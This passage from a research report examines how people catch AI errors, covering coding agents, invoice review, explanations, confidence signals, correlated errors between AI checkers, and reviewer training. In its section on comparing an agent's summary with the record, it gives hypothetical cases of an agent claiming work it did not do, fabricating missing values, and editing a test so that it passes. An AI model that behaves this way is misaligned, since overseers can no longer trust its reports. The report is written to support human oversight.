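| The code had a silent defect | 71 | |
| The participant did some extra checking | 65 | 6 relied on the compulsory checks |
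| The participant checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 | 23 had only generic checks, and in 2 the participant resolved the defect another way |
| The check produced revealing evidence | 35 | 5 involved a plausible but unrelated risk |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 | In 5, the participant misread the evidence |
| The participant resolved it | 26 | In 4, the participant recognised the defect but did not fix it |

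Of the 43 failures, 29 occurred because the participant never checked a specific risk. Most of these participants did check something, for instance by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its code. Participants who picked a relevant risk usually produced revealing evidence and understood it. Participants mainly lacked good questions to ask about the code, and more time on generic checks would probably not have helped.

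The five cases of misread evidence show why it helps to write down the right answer before running a test. A reviewer who has written "zero" before she runs the refund test can easily see that £50 is wrong, but without that note £50 can look like a sensible balance. The four cases where someone recognised a defect but did not fix it would have been less of a problem in a workplace where staff could escalate the defect.

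Participants' confidence gave almost no indication of whether they had succeeded. They rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks they failed (79%). In the second round, their confidence averaged 4.22 when they resolved the defect and 3.94 when they missed it. A manager will therefore learn little by asking "Are you sure?" Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing one person's tasks with each other. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved.

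Participants also spent longer on tasks in which they caught the defect, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 on tasks in which they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the code, so this does not show that five more minutes would have helped them catch the defects they missed. They spent 62% of their time not typing on tasks in which they caught the defect, compared with 43% on the others. This is consistent with pausing to read or think, and it suggests that employers should not judge reviewers by how much they type.

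Programming skill seemed to help. Self-rated beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are imprecise because only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents was not associated with success. Pitts and colleagues similarly found that AI literacy did not predict appropriate reliance among students.

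A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. In earlier interviews by the same researchers, one person recalled that discovering a nonexistent article in an AI's answer "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This contrast is weak evidence because the second group had only six people and the two groups did not all face the same tasks. Overall, participants resolved silent defects about as often after a visible failure as before one.

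Participants did better in the second round, resolving 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36 in the first. Between rounds, they saw the results for their first three solutions. They did extra checking on about 92% of tasks in both rounds, but recognised the defect more often in the second. Every participant saw their results, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of this feedback from that of practice.

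The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, because the rates for individual defects ranged from 1 in 12 to 9 in 12. Real reviewers might also do worse because of the low-prevalence effect, which makes people more likely to miss defects when they are rare. In this experiment, about half the code that passed the automatic checks was defective. However, one participant said they would have checked more carefully if the task had been serious.

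### Asking the same model to check its work

Many of the generic checks consisted of asking the agent to check its own code. This is easy and produces a reassuring answer, but the answer is weak evidence that the code is correct, for two reasons.

An AI system that checks its own work may repeat its original mistake. If it mistook a refund for a cancellation when writing code, it may do so again when reviewing that code, and any tests it writes may expect the wrong total. A check by the same model is therefore not independent, although a different model may have different weaknesses.

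The request "Check this" is also too vague. It does not specify a requirement, so the reviewer cannot tell from an approval what the system examined. Suppose the AI system is asked to check the invoice table and approves 95% of the correct entries and 80% of the wrong ones. If 2% of all entries are wrong, an entry it approves still has a 1.7% chance of being wrong. If the employee instead checks the entries against the original invoices herself, accepts all the correct ones and overlooks 5% of the wrong ones, an entry she accepts has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

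Repeating the request may add very little, because the answers are likely to miss the same errors. The New York lawyer's brief still contained 14 invented cases after three rounds of AI review, and the self-checking agent in *Fail Loudly* still made many silent errors.

An AI system can still help with checking. The employee could ask it to run the code on one £50 charge and one £50 refund and show her the total. Because she chose the risk to test and knows the total should be zero, she does not depend on the system's assessment of its own work. Dissanayake and colleagues similarly think that AI-written tests are useful if the person understands what the tests cover, what they leave out and what the results mean. One participant noticed that the supplied example did not test capital letters, tried them and found the defect.

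### Comparing an agent's account with the record

An agent usually finishes with a summary of what it did, which the reviewer can split into claims like any other AI-written text. Tang and colleagues, cited by Dissanayake and colleagues, analyzed 20,574 real coding sessions and found that some failures arose because agents implemented or reported something that did not match the developer's intent.

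The record of an agent's work is better evidence of what it did than its own report. The record includes the log, which lists the agent's actions in order, and the changed files, which the reviewer can compare with the earlier versions. A reviewer can use this record to check, for example, an agent's report that it read all 1,000 invoices, removed three duplicates, updated the refund rule and passed every test.

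| The agent's claim | What to open | What the employee might find |
|---|---|---|
| It read all 1,000 invoices | The log of opened files | It opened 988, and the other 12 failed to load |
| It removed three duplicates | The table before and after the change | Four rows are missing |
| It passed every test | The times of the test run and of the last edit | It ran the tests before it changed the refund rule |
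| It changed only the refund rule in the code | The list of changed files | It also edited one of the tests |

The first discrepancy could be the hardest to find without the log. If the agent filled in the 12 missing amounts from each supplier's previous bill, the row count would be right, the total would look normal and every amount would match the supplier's history. But the log would show that the agent never opened those invoices.

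In the second case, the employee should look at the rows themselves. The fourth missing row might be a real duplicate that the agent did not mention, or a second delivery from the same supplier at the same price. In the last case, the employee should read the edited test, because an agent can make a failing test pass by changing the test's expected result.

A reviewer should compare the AI's summary of its work with the record of what it did. She should look for claims that the record does not support and for actions that the summary omits, such as an email to a supplier or a deleted file. If the record is too long to read in full, she can begin with failed steps, actions outside the assigned task and anything hard to undo, especially payments.

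The log must come from the software that runs the agent's tools. If the agent writes the log or can edit it, the log is no more reliable than the agent's summary. Even a trustworthy log cannot show whether the agent read each invoice correctly, so the employee still has to compare some of the entries with the originals.

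## What explanations, prompts and second AI models add to a human check

Software can help the employee who reviews the invoice table. It can prompt her for her own reading before it shows her the AI's, explain how the AI system chose a cost category, colour doubtful rows red, or run a second AI model to check the first one's work. Each aid changes her task and can mislead her in a different way.

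| Aid | What the employee does differently | Cost | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first | She reads the invoice and enters the amount before she sees the AI's figure | Almost as much time as doing the work herself | She sticks to a wrong first answer |
| Forced pause | She has to wait before she can approve | Time and patience | She waits without thinking |
| Justifying acceptance | She states why the result is right, or what it assumes | Time and some irritation | She enters a stock reason |
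| Explanation | She reads the AI's reasons as well as its answer | Reading time | The reasons sound good and the answer is wrong |
| Confidence signal | She spends more time on the rows marked as doubtful | Somebody must test the signal against known errors | The AI is confident and wrong |
| Second model | She settles disagreements between the models | Fees and more false alarms | Both models make the same mistake |

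### Fewer accepted errors or better judgement

An aid can lead a reviewer to accept fewer wrong outputs just by making her more willing to reject any output, so she also rejects more correct ones. A warning banner above the invoice table might have only this effect, but a link to each original invoice could make the employee better at telling wrong entries from correct ones.

Studies of these aids therefore need to measure over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice) separately. Appropriate reliance requires little of either. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier experiments that several popular interventions reduce over-reliance without improving appropriate reliance.

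### Answering first, pausing and justifying

One of those interventions is cognitive forcing, a process design that makes people think before they can go on. It comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, forcing people to think about the AI's suggestion reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people found the most effective versions frustrating.

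Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested which questions work best. They gave 214 people writing tasks for which an AI system produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions. Another had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental effort. Asking both was no better and may have been worse. Yet participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a company that chooses prompts by staff preference could pick the wrong one. For the cost report, a question about assumptions might be "How does this total treat refunds?"

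Forced pauses seem to reduce over-reliance on AI advice but not under-reliance. This result comes from *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), in which lay people answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each participant answered 30 problems, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI, and rated their trust in the AI after each one. Doctors' reliance on the AI also varied with their trust. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

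Explanations helped more when they were matched to the person's trust in the AI. The system gave reasons for its advice when trust was low and reasons why the advice might be wrong when trust was high. In the best case, this reduced inappropriate reliance by 38% and improved accuracy by 20%. But the method requires knowing how much someone trusts the AI at that moment. Participants reported their own trust, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not estimate trust accurately enough from behaviour alone. Participants also learned the right answer after every problem, which invoice reviewers rarely do.

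All these participants answered first and still accepted some wrong advice, so answering first protects only partially. It can also make good advice less useful. Earlier research on diagnostic software found that suggestions helped physicians before they had formed a first hypothesis and made little difference afterwards. Radiologists who give the AI's evidence too little weight, as in the chest X-ray experiment, might give it even less once they have committed to an answer.

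The extra work also limits where a company can use this method. An employee who reads all 1,000 invoices before seeing the AI's table has done the whole task herself. But she can read the largest 50 first, and it takes little effort to write down the total she expects for the whole table, such as £420,000, before opening the report.

### Explanations of the answer

Explanations are popular because they seem to let a reviewer check the reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with specialists. The researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short text and scans. One group had no AI. The other three saw GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as five diagnoses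 in order of likelihood, or as step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% interval) | Agreed with GPT-4 when it was right | Agreed with GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
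| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was right. For the ranked list, "agreed" means the radiologist gave the list's first diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find GPT-4's errors. The last column supports this only in comparison with the ranked list, because radiologists who saw the reasoning agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. The list's poor performance is the clearer result. In three of the 20 cases, the right answer was further down the list, but radiologists mostly gave the first diagnosis even when it was wrong. A list of five diagnoses may also discourage people from considering others.

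Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw a bare diagnosis, with an interval from 0.3 to 14.2, but the difference was no longer significant at the usual level after adjustment for the radiologists' backgrounds. Some of it may also have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. Scores were still higher with the reasoning format after a statistical adjustment for this. But on the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, radiologists scored 94% with the reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the bare diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant advantage.

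Other research suggests that explanations help when they make checking the AI's answer easier than doing the task without the AI. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes experiments in which such explanations reduced over-reliance, and others in which explanations increased it. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations have raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while sources helped people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. If the AI system explains that £14,800 is "the total shown at the bottom of the invoice", the employee learns little. She could check the figure at a glance if the system showed a picture of that part of the invoice beside it.

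### Can a reader see that the answer is wrong?

Zhu and colleagues call this property error verifiability, the degree to which the reasons given with an answer let a reader judge whether it is correct. To measure it, they first have a reader judge the answer without the reasons. This sorts the answers into four groups:

- wrong answers that the reader accepted (FP);
- wrong answers that the reader rejected (TN);
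- right answers that the reader rejected (FN);
- right answers that the reader accepted (TP).

A reader then judges the answers with the reasons, and v is the share of correct judgements in each group. The score is the plain average:

v_bal = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4

If an AI system is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts all its outputs is also right 90% of the time. But that reader scores 0 in the first two groups and 1 in the others, so their v_bal is 0.5, the same as guessing.

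In one study, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time without the AI's reasoning and 80.9% with it. The difference is small, but the reasoning did not help much. For the larger comparison of seven models, Zhu and colleagues used AI raters, whose judgements agreed only moderately with the students'.

More accurate models tended to have lower verifiability, mainly because the raters were worse at recognising their wrong answers. This may be partly because a strong model's remaining mistakes are likely to be on hard questions. But the researchers also followed individual models through training. After one model was trained on preferred answers, the raters' success rate on wrong answers they had first accepted fell from 72% to 60%. This kind of training may make both right and wrong answers more convincing.

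Rewriting the reasons as numbered steps or in simpler language did not reliably help. Making the least confident answers sound unsure didn't either, because the models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Two methods that added information did help. For mathematics, a model compared the answer with several other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim, and the rewritten text marked the false ones. The gains in v_bal were modest, between 0.02 and 0.09. By the same logic, a clearer commentary would help someone checking the cost report less than a note that the supplier's statement shows a different total.

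### Confidence signals

A confidence signal helps a reviewer decide where to look, so she can spend ten minutes on one doubtful row instead of a second on each of 600. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, posted June 2026) tested such a signal in a trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the advice contained a deliberate, clinically serious error.

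The design combined two cues: a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on medical tests, and a traffic light for each case based on three AI models' average confidence in the advice. The light was red if that average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%. According to the registered plan, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the three models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.1 was rating advice from its own model. A control group saw the advice without either cue.

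Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016), so the true benefit could be trivial or large. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in marked the alternatives considered, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Qazi and colleagues planned to analyse the final diagnosis and the different colours separately, but the trial's abstract gives only the overall score. That score combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it cannot show whether the physicians relied on the AI more appropriately or just became more critical of it.

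Half the advice in the trial was wrong, which makes a warning light look more useful than it would be for invoices. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. When half the outputs are wrong, eight of nine red lights mark a wrong output. In the invoice process, where 2% of outputs are wrong, only one in seven does, and the employee may soon start to ignore the lights.

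### Using confidence to decide who checks

A company can also use confidence to decide which outputs a person sees at all. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web for each sentence, chose quotations, reasoned about the claims and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority. Verdicts with higher confidence were more accurate.

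The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's answers for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

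The researchers then compared nine ways of showing people the AI's work against giving them no help. On the 280 hard sentences, people who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI was right (86%). When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, so their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Seeing two opposing AI arguments did not make people over-rely on the AI, but it did not help them either, perhaps because they ignored so much text.

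Only the format that showed the search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning and verdict, improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI was right, people's accuracy rose from 71% to 79%, and when it was wrong, their accuracy did not change significantly. This is the best example in these studies of an aid that helps people rely on AI appropriately. With majority votes from people who saw this evidence, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

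That last figure is probably somewhat too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, and people who had taken part before could take part again. With practice, accuracy without help on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7% in a later round. In that round, seeing the evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly, and seeing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made people less accurate on the hard sentences. An aid that helps new employees may therefore hinder them once they have more experience.

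A confidence signal helped the physicians but not the fact-checkers, possibly because the traffic light showed physicians which cases to doubt, whereas the fact-checkers saw the score beside a verdict on sentences that were nearly all doubtful. This explanation is a guess, because the trials also differed in the people, the task and the AI.

Routing also misses some errors. No person saw the roughly 125 sentences that the AI got wrong with confidence above 62%, and these account for about three quarters of the roughly 167 errors left in the best combined system.

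### When two checkers miss the same errors

Suppose two AI checkers each miss 30% of wrong entries. Out of 100 wrong entries, the first misses 30. If the second is no more likely to miss those 30 than any others, it misses 30% of them, which leaves nine:

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

This calculation needs the misses to be independent. If the first checker's 30 misses are all smudged invoices, and the second cannot read smudged invoices either, all 30 get through and the second checker has added nothing. When both checkers miss a share m of the errors and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

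m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

At a correlation of 0.56, both checkers miss 0.09 + 0.56 × 0.21, or about 21%, of errors. In the invoice process, 4.2 of the week's 20 errors would pass both checkers instead of 1.8. The share can also fall below 9% if the second checker is especially good at catching what the first one misses.

The correlation of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). In that study, AI models picked the better of two answers to a question. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Reading invoices is a different task, so the correlation there could be higher or lower.

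Hossain and colleagues use such correlations to calculate how many independent judges a group is worth. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The three models were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller, openly available models were worth only about 3.5, even though their average correlation was just 0.21.

Mixing strong and weak models made their errors more independent but didn't always improve the decisions. On one set of questions, the majority vote of a mixed group of 11 models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. On another set, the mixed group did better, with 71% against 68%. A company therefore has to test a combination on cases with known answers before relying on it.

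Shared errors are also common in other tasks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

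Giving the checking model more evidence may therefore be more useful than switching to another company's model. If a smudge on a scanned invoice makes £1,480 look like £14,800, another company's model may misread it in the same way. A model that also has the supplier's monthly statement can detect that the totals disagree, even if it made the original mistake.

### How much checking AI should take over

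A strong argument for giving AI most of the checking is that it can check every item. An employee who opens 50 of the 1,000 invoices at random will find, on average, one of the week's 20 errors. An AI checker that opens all of them and misses 30% of the errors will find 14. Even if two checkers tend to miss the same errors, together they cannot miss more than the better one misses alone, so a second checker that misses only 5% is useful however similar it is to the first.

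The AI was also more accurate than people in several of these experiments. The fact-checker beat individual raters by more than 12 points. GPT-4 beat every group of radiologists in the study of explanations, including the groups that could see its advice. Adding a person to an accurate system can make the result worse, and current systems are much better than the ones in these experiments.

The best reply is that the AI checker's 5% miss rate may be an underestimate if another AI model measured it, because that model will count shared mistakes as correct answers. Kim and colleagues observed this in AI judges, which overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. The more alike the models become, the lower the miss rate will appear. A trustworthy miss rate requires cases that someone has checked against independent evidence, such as the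 original invoices or a bank statement.

This reply justifies having people check selected rows rather than reread every one. They should see the disagreements, the outputs where a mistake would be serious, and a random sample of the rows that every AI checker has approved. In the invoice process, the employee could check 50 randomly chosen approved rows a week. If 4.2 errors were getting through each week, the chance of finding none in 20 weeks would be only about 1%. Finding none would therefore be good evidence that fewer errors are getting through, and that evidence would not depend on one AI model's assessment of another.

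## Training people to detect AI errors

However much checking a company hands over to AI, some employees still have to recognise wrong entries. Training for this ranges from a few minutes of reading to weeks of supervised checking. The kinds of training differ mainly in what the learner practises.

| Kind of training | What the invoice employee practises |
|---|---|
| General AI literacy | Explaining how AI systems work and writing instructions for them |
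| Warning | Nothing, since she only reads that the system makes mistakes |
| Description of typical failures | Recognising particular errors, such as a lost decimal point, in examples |
| Experience of failures | Working with the system while it makes mistakes, and noticing them herself |
| Repeated checking with feedback | Judging entry after entry and then learning which judgements were right |

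### A 20-hour course for physicians

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan took part in a trial after completing a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive error-free advice and 22 to receive advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

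Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given partly wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians given partly wrong advice also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

The course did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice, but the trial does not show whether it helped, because everyone in the trial had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost 30 points, which would mean the course was very effective, or the same 14, which would mean it did nothing to protect them.

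The comparison group had correct advice rather than no advice, so part of the gap comes from help that the other group did not get. Suppose a physician would score 60% alone, 85% with correct advice and 73% when half the advice is wrong. The errors lower this physician's score by 12 points, but the physician still does better than with no advice. An earlier trial by the same team makes this plausible. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians with access to a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The two trials had different participants, so their scores are not directly comparable.

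*Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026), the notice for a talk about the trials, misdescribes two results. It gives the 14-point drop as relative to "unassisted physicians", but the trial had no such group. It also attributes an adjusted gain of 27.5 points in the earlier trial to AI literacy training, but both groups had that training and only one had the language model. The later traffic-light trial by Qazi and colleagues doesn't test training either, because all 72 physicians had received it.

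To test a course, researchers need to give it to some people and not others, then show everyone the same mix of right and wrong AI advice.

### Short lessons on how AI works

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) ran an experiment with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. They randomly assigned 17 students to read a brief introduction to ChatGPT and the other 19 to read a longer text that also explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. The longer text took an average of 3.4 more minutes to read. All the students then solved eight mathematics puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, four of which were wrong.

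Students who had read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9% in the other group, but the difference was not significant. They also rejected 36.8% of the right recommendations, compared with 19.1%, and this difference was significant. The group averages correspond to a sensitivity (d') of about 0.37 with the longer text and 0.73 without it. With so few students, this is not good evidence that the text made them worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, but there is no sign that it made them better.

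One possible reason is that the students already knew about ChatGPT's limitations. Those who read the longer text did not report learning significantly more about them than the other group, nor did they take longer over their decisions. Across both groups, students who took longer accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more right ones. Telling people to slow down might therefore make them more doubtful without making them more accurate.

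Short texts sometimes work. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI advice. The advice was simulated, and people may treat ChatGPT differently.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that a more active lesson changed people's behaviour. Some of the 274 American adults in the experiment played a game in which they acted as a language model going through its training, and the others watched a video on the history of AI. An AI agent then tried to persuade them to donate to charity, hand over money for no particular cause or choose a featured hotel. Those who had played the game had 42% lower odds of being persuaded. However, the game may have made people harder to persuade in general, since the share persuaded was lower in all three situations, including when the money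 would go to Save the Children. Resisting persuasion is also a different skill from finding an error such as a misread invoice.

### A workshop with practice

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models produce text and why they fail. They also practised in small groups by predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, trying it, evaluating the answer and revising the prompt if necessary.

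Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot, and so did pupils who had not attended the workshop. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of these prompts left out information that the chatbot needed, but the researchers did not tell the pupils this.

| Result | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an inadequate prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
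| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an inadequate prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The difference for good prompts was not significant, so there is no clear evidence that the workshop made pupils reject good material. Their ability to tell good prompts from inadequate ones did not improve significantly either (d' was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without). The largest change was in the follow-up questions. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop strengthened the link between noticing a problem and acting on it. A stronger link would be valuable in a workplace too, since some participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment recognised a defect and left it in.

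The workshop's results look better than those of the Estonian text, perhaps because the pupils practised or because they had two hours instead of three minutes. The evidence is weaker in one respect, because Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable instead of assigning individual pupils at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also excluded from the analysis 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The study did not cover checking facts against outside sources, which is most of what the invoice employee does.

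Neither pupils' self-reports about AI nor those about their own thinking predicted how they behaved or how well they did. An employer who evaluates a course by asking staff whether they feel more capable may therefore learn very little.

### Warnings and descriptions of failures

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings. Participants sorted images of tissue samples as diseased or healthy, depending on whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of 60 images. It was wrong on ten, all with the same 40:60 mix of colours. Participants then sorted 25 more images without the AI.

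The percentages below are error rates for the kind of image that the AI got wrong. For the second experiment, they are averages of its two versions.

| Experiment | What participants read about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
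| 2 (198 people online) | AI systems can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people online) | The same general warning | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | The same general warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Warnings reduced errors in the first two experiments. In the third, which repeated the second with an extra group, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Both groups with AI did far worse than people who worked without it, so participants were making mistakes that most of them could have avoided.

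Two of the apparent findings are weaker than they appear in the table. In the first experiment, the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not significant, although "20% wrong" looks more effective. In the third experiment, Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning kept people from repeating the AI's mistakes after the AI was turned off. They base this on the unwarned group doing significantly worse than people who had never had the AI, while the warned group did not. They found no significant difference when they compared the warned and unwarned groups directly.

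Participants rarely rejected correct suggestions, and the warnings did not noticeably change this. In the first experiment, people who read that 20% of suggestions were wrong made errors on 7% of the hardest images with correct suggestions, compared with 5% for people who read nothing about accuracy. A warning probably does little harm when people can see the right answer for themselves, as they could here. The Estonian students had to solve a puzzle to find out whether ChatGPT was right, and extra doubt did them more harm.

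The unwarned students in the first experiment estimated afterwards that 22% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, when the true figure was 17%. Most of the errors therefore cannot be explained by students not knowing that the AI made mistakes. A reviewer can know how often a system fails and still not know which of its answers to doubt.

A description of typical failures can supply that information. In these experiments, it might have told participants to count the cells whenever the two colours were nearly equal. Vicente and Matute did not test such a message, but Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin that tested a similar one. A short text warning people that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar kinds of data significantly reduced over-reliance. In the invoice process, the description could be a page of real examples showing that the system omits decimal points on one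 supplier's layout and sometimes treats refunds as charges. The page needs regular updates, because an employee who looks only for last year's errors may miss new ones.

### Practising with a system that fails

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared telling people that an automated aid can fail with having them experience its failures. Engineering students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand in a simulated spacecraft life-support system. They then supervised the system with an aid that raised an alarm when something went wrong and suggested a diagnosis.

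The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check the system themselves. Half of them practised with an aid that raised no alarm for two faults. They had to record every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done. The other half practised with an aid that never failed.

In the test, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then gave no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed alarms. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second missed it too. The first group had apparently learned to catch such faults only after the aid failed once during the test, despite the earlier warning.

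The training did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. When the aid raised an alarm for the last fault but misdiagnosed it, about 74% of the students followed the diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, students who practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for missing alarms. An invoice employee who practises only with misread amounts may therefore be no better at noticing that the system has left an invoice out.

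The 2008 experiment used the results of only 23 students, but a larger one supports the value of experiencing a failure. In *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), 88 engineering students used a similar aid, which gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail before followed that diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. In the longest sessions, students who had seen an early failure also kept checking more thoroughly, even though the aid then gave 19 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row.

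Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the information they needed to reject it. Four of these five seemed to have looked at the information without properly taking it in. Trainers should therefore ask reviewers what the evidence showed, as well as whether they opened it.

Neither experiment measured whether experiencing failures made students reject more correct diagnoses, so such practice could have the same drawback as the Estonian text. The students also worked in a simulation and took the tests within hours of the failures. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments' results are compatible with that conclusion if "prevented" means eliminated, since some trained students still made the errors, but they show that the right practice can make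 a large difference.

### Seeded errors

Real work gives poor practice in detecting errors, because errors are rare and nobody tells the invoice employee which ones she missed. A trainer can seed the work with errors and, knowing where they are, give her feedback on every one.

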